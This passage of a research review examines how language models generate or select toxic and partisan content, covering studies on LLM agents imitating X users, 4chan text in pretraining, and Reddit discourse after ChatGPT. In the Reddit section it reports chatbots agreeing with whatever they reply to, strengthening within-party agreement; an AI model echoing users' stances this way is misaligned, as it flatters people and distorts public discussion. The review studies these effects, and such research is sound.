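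A model with low default toxicity can still write toxic text. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek imitate 1,186 real X users during the 2024 American presidential election. Each model replied to posts that the user had replied to. In one condition, it received only the user's political leaning, and in the other, it received the user's names, profile and 30 earlier tweets.

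About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic, meaning they scored above 0.6 on Perspective. Every model wrote few toxic replies when given only a political leaning. Toxic replies became more common when the models were given example tweets, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. A reply at the 80th percentile is at least as toxic as 80% of those tweets. If a model copied a user's tone accurately, its replies should be spread fairly evenly across the percentiles. Replies from nearly all the models tended to rank above the middle, and those from Google's often ranked at the very top. The models also exaggerated users' politics. With examples in the prompt, the share of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users that matched their party rose from about 45% to 95%, while the share of its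 replies for neutral users that were neutral fell from 71% to 13%.

A few dozen tweets can therefore largely undo whatever keeps default writing civil. This supports the idea that fine-tuning doesn't remove a model's ability to write hostile text. It doesn't show how much hostility fine-tuning had suppressed, because Nudo and colleagues tested no base models. The human toxicity rate was only 5%, so a base model given only a user's party might also write mostly civil replies.

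This result also weakens the part of the hypothesis that ties hostility to selecting text rather than writing it, because the models here wrote their text and the hostility still reappeared. Hostility seems to depend on whether the task calls for hostile content.

### Training on 4chan

Developers have long filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, on the assumption that a model can't reproduce what it wasn't trained on. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues showed in 2023 that this filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

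Li and colleagues then tested what happens after fine-tuning. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on C4, which contains little toxic text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Across versions, they raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 text the same. They trained each version with two random seeds.

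The table compares the versions with 0% and 10% 4chan text. The models continued prompts from two standard collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Test and 4chan share | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| ToxiGen, 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
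| Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

Adding 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after DPO it was much less toxic than the model trained without it. At a 4chan share of 20%, however, toxicity after DPO was rising again on both tests.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts end up sharing a direction with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training text, reducing it also disturbs the concepts that share its direction. More toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. To check this, the team trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean one. This difference is small,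 but the improvement was concentrated in a few parts of the network that had become specialised in toxicity.

As a second method of control, the team shifted the activations of the 30 best-performing of those parts away from toxicity while the model wrote. A weak shift reduced the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 36.3 in the clean model, and from 49.5 to 16.3 in the one trained with 10% 4chan text, with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text.

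Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the proposed sequence of learning followed by suppression. Pretraining data determined how well the model recognised toxicity, and fine-tuning acted on what it had learned. Tice and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the model they trained on extra stories about AI behaving badly.

Two results fit less well. The model trained only on C4 still scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, so a model needs very little toxic training text to continue a toxic opening with more toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models consistently detected toxic text better than their base versions did, so fine-tuning may teach models to recognise toxicity as well as suppress it. But base models are bad at answering questions of any sort, so they may have recognised the toxicity and failed to answer in the required format.

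### More partisan but less hostile

If fine-tuning suppresses hostility but not political content, text that people write with a chatbot's help should be civil but still partisan. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on Reddit's largest political forum.

Wang and colleagues analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, along with the same months a year earlier. They scored political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing the wording with that of speeches in Congress. Relative to the change a year earlier, liberal authors' comments moved about 0.003 to the left and conservative authors' about 0.003 to the right. They calculate that this shift is enough to move a typical comment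 into the most extreme 30% on its side. Average toxicity, measured with Detoxify, fell by about 0.002, roughly 1% of its mean of 0.173.

Their explanation is that chatbots agree with whatever they are replying to. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved towards the stance of the original post, which strengthened agreement within each party more than it softened disagreement between parties. If this is right, the polarisation comes from the chatbots' tendency to agree rather than from a political lean in the model. Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar tendency to accommodate the asker.

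The link to AI is doubtful, though, because the researchers had to infer which comments were AI-assisted. They used an older detector that gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although ChatGPT did not exist for about three quarters of the period they studied. They labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted. Long, formal comments written without AI could easily fall into this group.

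The fall in hostility is even harder to attribute to chatbots. It also occurred in comments that the detector classed as human-written, and it was larger among the most active commenters, whose writing had changed least in the direction of AI text. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments improved the tone of the whole forum. The months before ChatGPT's release included the 2022 midterm campaign, and the comparison year had no midterms, so hostility may also have fallen because the election was over. The researchers checked whether other dates could explain the changes in political slant, but the checks they describe don't address hostility.

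Polarisation can mean different things. Wang and colleagues measured how partisan the wording was, while the score that Pagan and colleagues used largely tracks whether a post is about news. A post can score high on either measure without being rude.

### From writing to selecting

In feed selection, models picked more toxic posts when asked for engagement and less toxic ones when asked for information. This reversal is the main evidence that selecting brings back learned associations. Sentiment also changed with the prompt. When the prompt asked for posts that would get likes, shares and comments, Claude's choices were 0.153 more negative than the pool and Gemini's were 0.134 more negative. When it asked for posts that would go viral, the models chose more positive and less polarising posts, so they apparently distinguish between content that spreads and content that starts arguments.

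This looks more like models applying knowledge than revealing a suppressed preference. They avoided toxic posts when asked to inform, but they should have chosen them under every prompt if they had a general preference for hostility that fine-tuning suppressed only in their writing. The hypothesis therefore works better in a modified form, in which pretraining gives models knowledge about hostile and negative content, fine-tuning makes them civil by default, and the task determines whether they use that knowledge.

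Even this version doesn't explain the differences between providers. Under the engagement prompt, GPT-4o mini's choices were only 0.027 more negative and 0.028 more toxic than the pool, both about a fifth of Claude's figures. Shared web text can't explain that gap, but model size or fine-tuning could.

Toxicity falls during fine-tuning, but political lean doesn't. In Rozado's comparison of models' writing, conversational models leaned further left than base models, though noise may have exaggerated the difference. Companies say they want neither bias, but they seem to have had far more success with toxicity.

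One reason may be that preference data affects tone more than political views. Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback for DPO, and toxicity in the model trained with 10% 4chan text fell from 46.1 to 13.0 on one test. When Bhatia and colleagues used the same dataset for DPO, political stances barely changed, which they attributed to the paired answers differing mainly in tone and style. Toxicity is largely a matter of tone, so the same pairs could make a model politer without changing its politics. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, and DPO did little to reduce toxicity in the model trained only on C4.

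In feed selection, the political bias may also be a by-product of other preferences. Pagan and colleagues found that knowing an author's politics barely improved predictions of which posts the models would choose once the predictions took content into account. The models also chose posts with longer words more often, which suggests a preference for formal writing. Like the preference for news, this could help the left-leaning authors in the sample even if the models didn't favour their views. The political bias in feeds would then have a different cause from the lean in chatbots' answers about abortion or taxes, where the model has to take a position or decline to.

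A direct test would have the same model write posts meant to attract comments and choose such posts from a pool, both before and after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning should make the written posts much less toxic but barely change the choices. A base model couldn't follow the instruction, but researchers could show it several pools with the most-discussed post marked and let it continue the pattern.

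Li and colleagues' models would suit this test well because they differ only in the amount of 4chan text in their training data. That text came from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, so researchers could also measure the models' political lean and check whether fine-tuning reduces it less than it reduces toxicity. But the models have only about a billion weights and may be too weak to choose sensibly among 100 posts.
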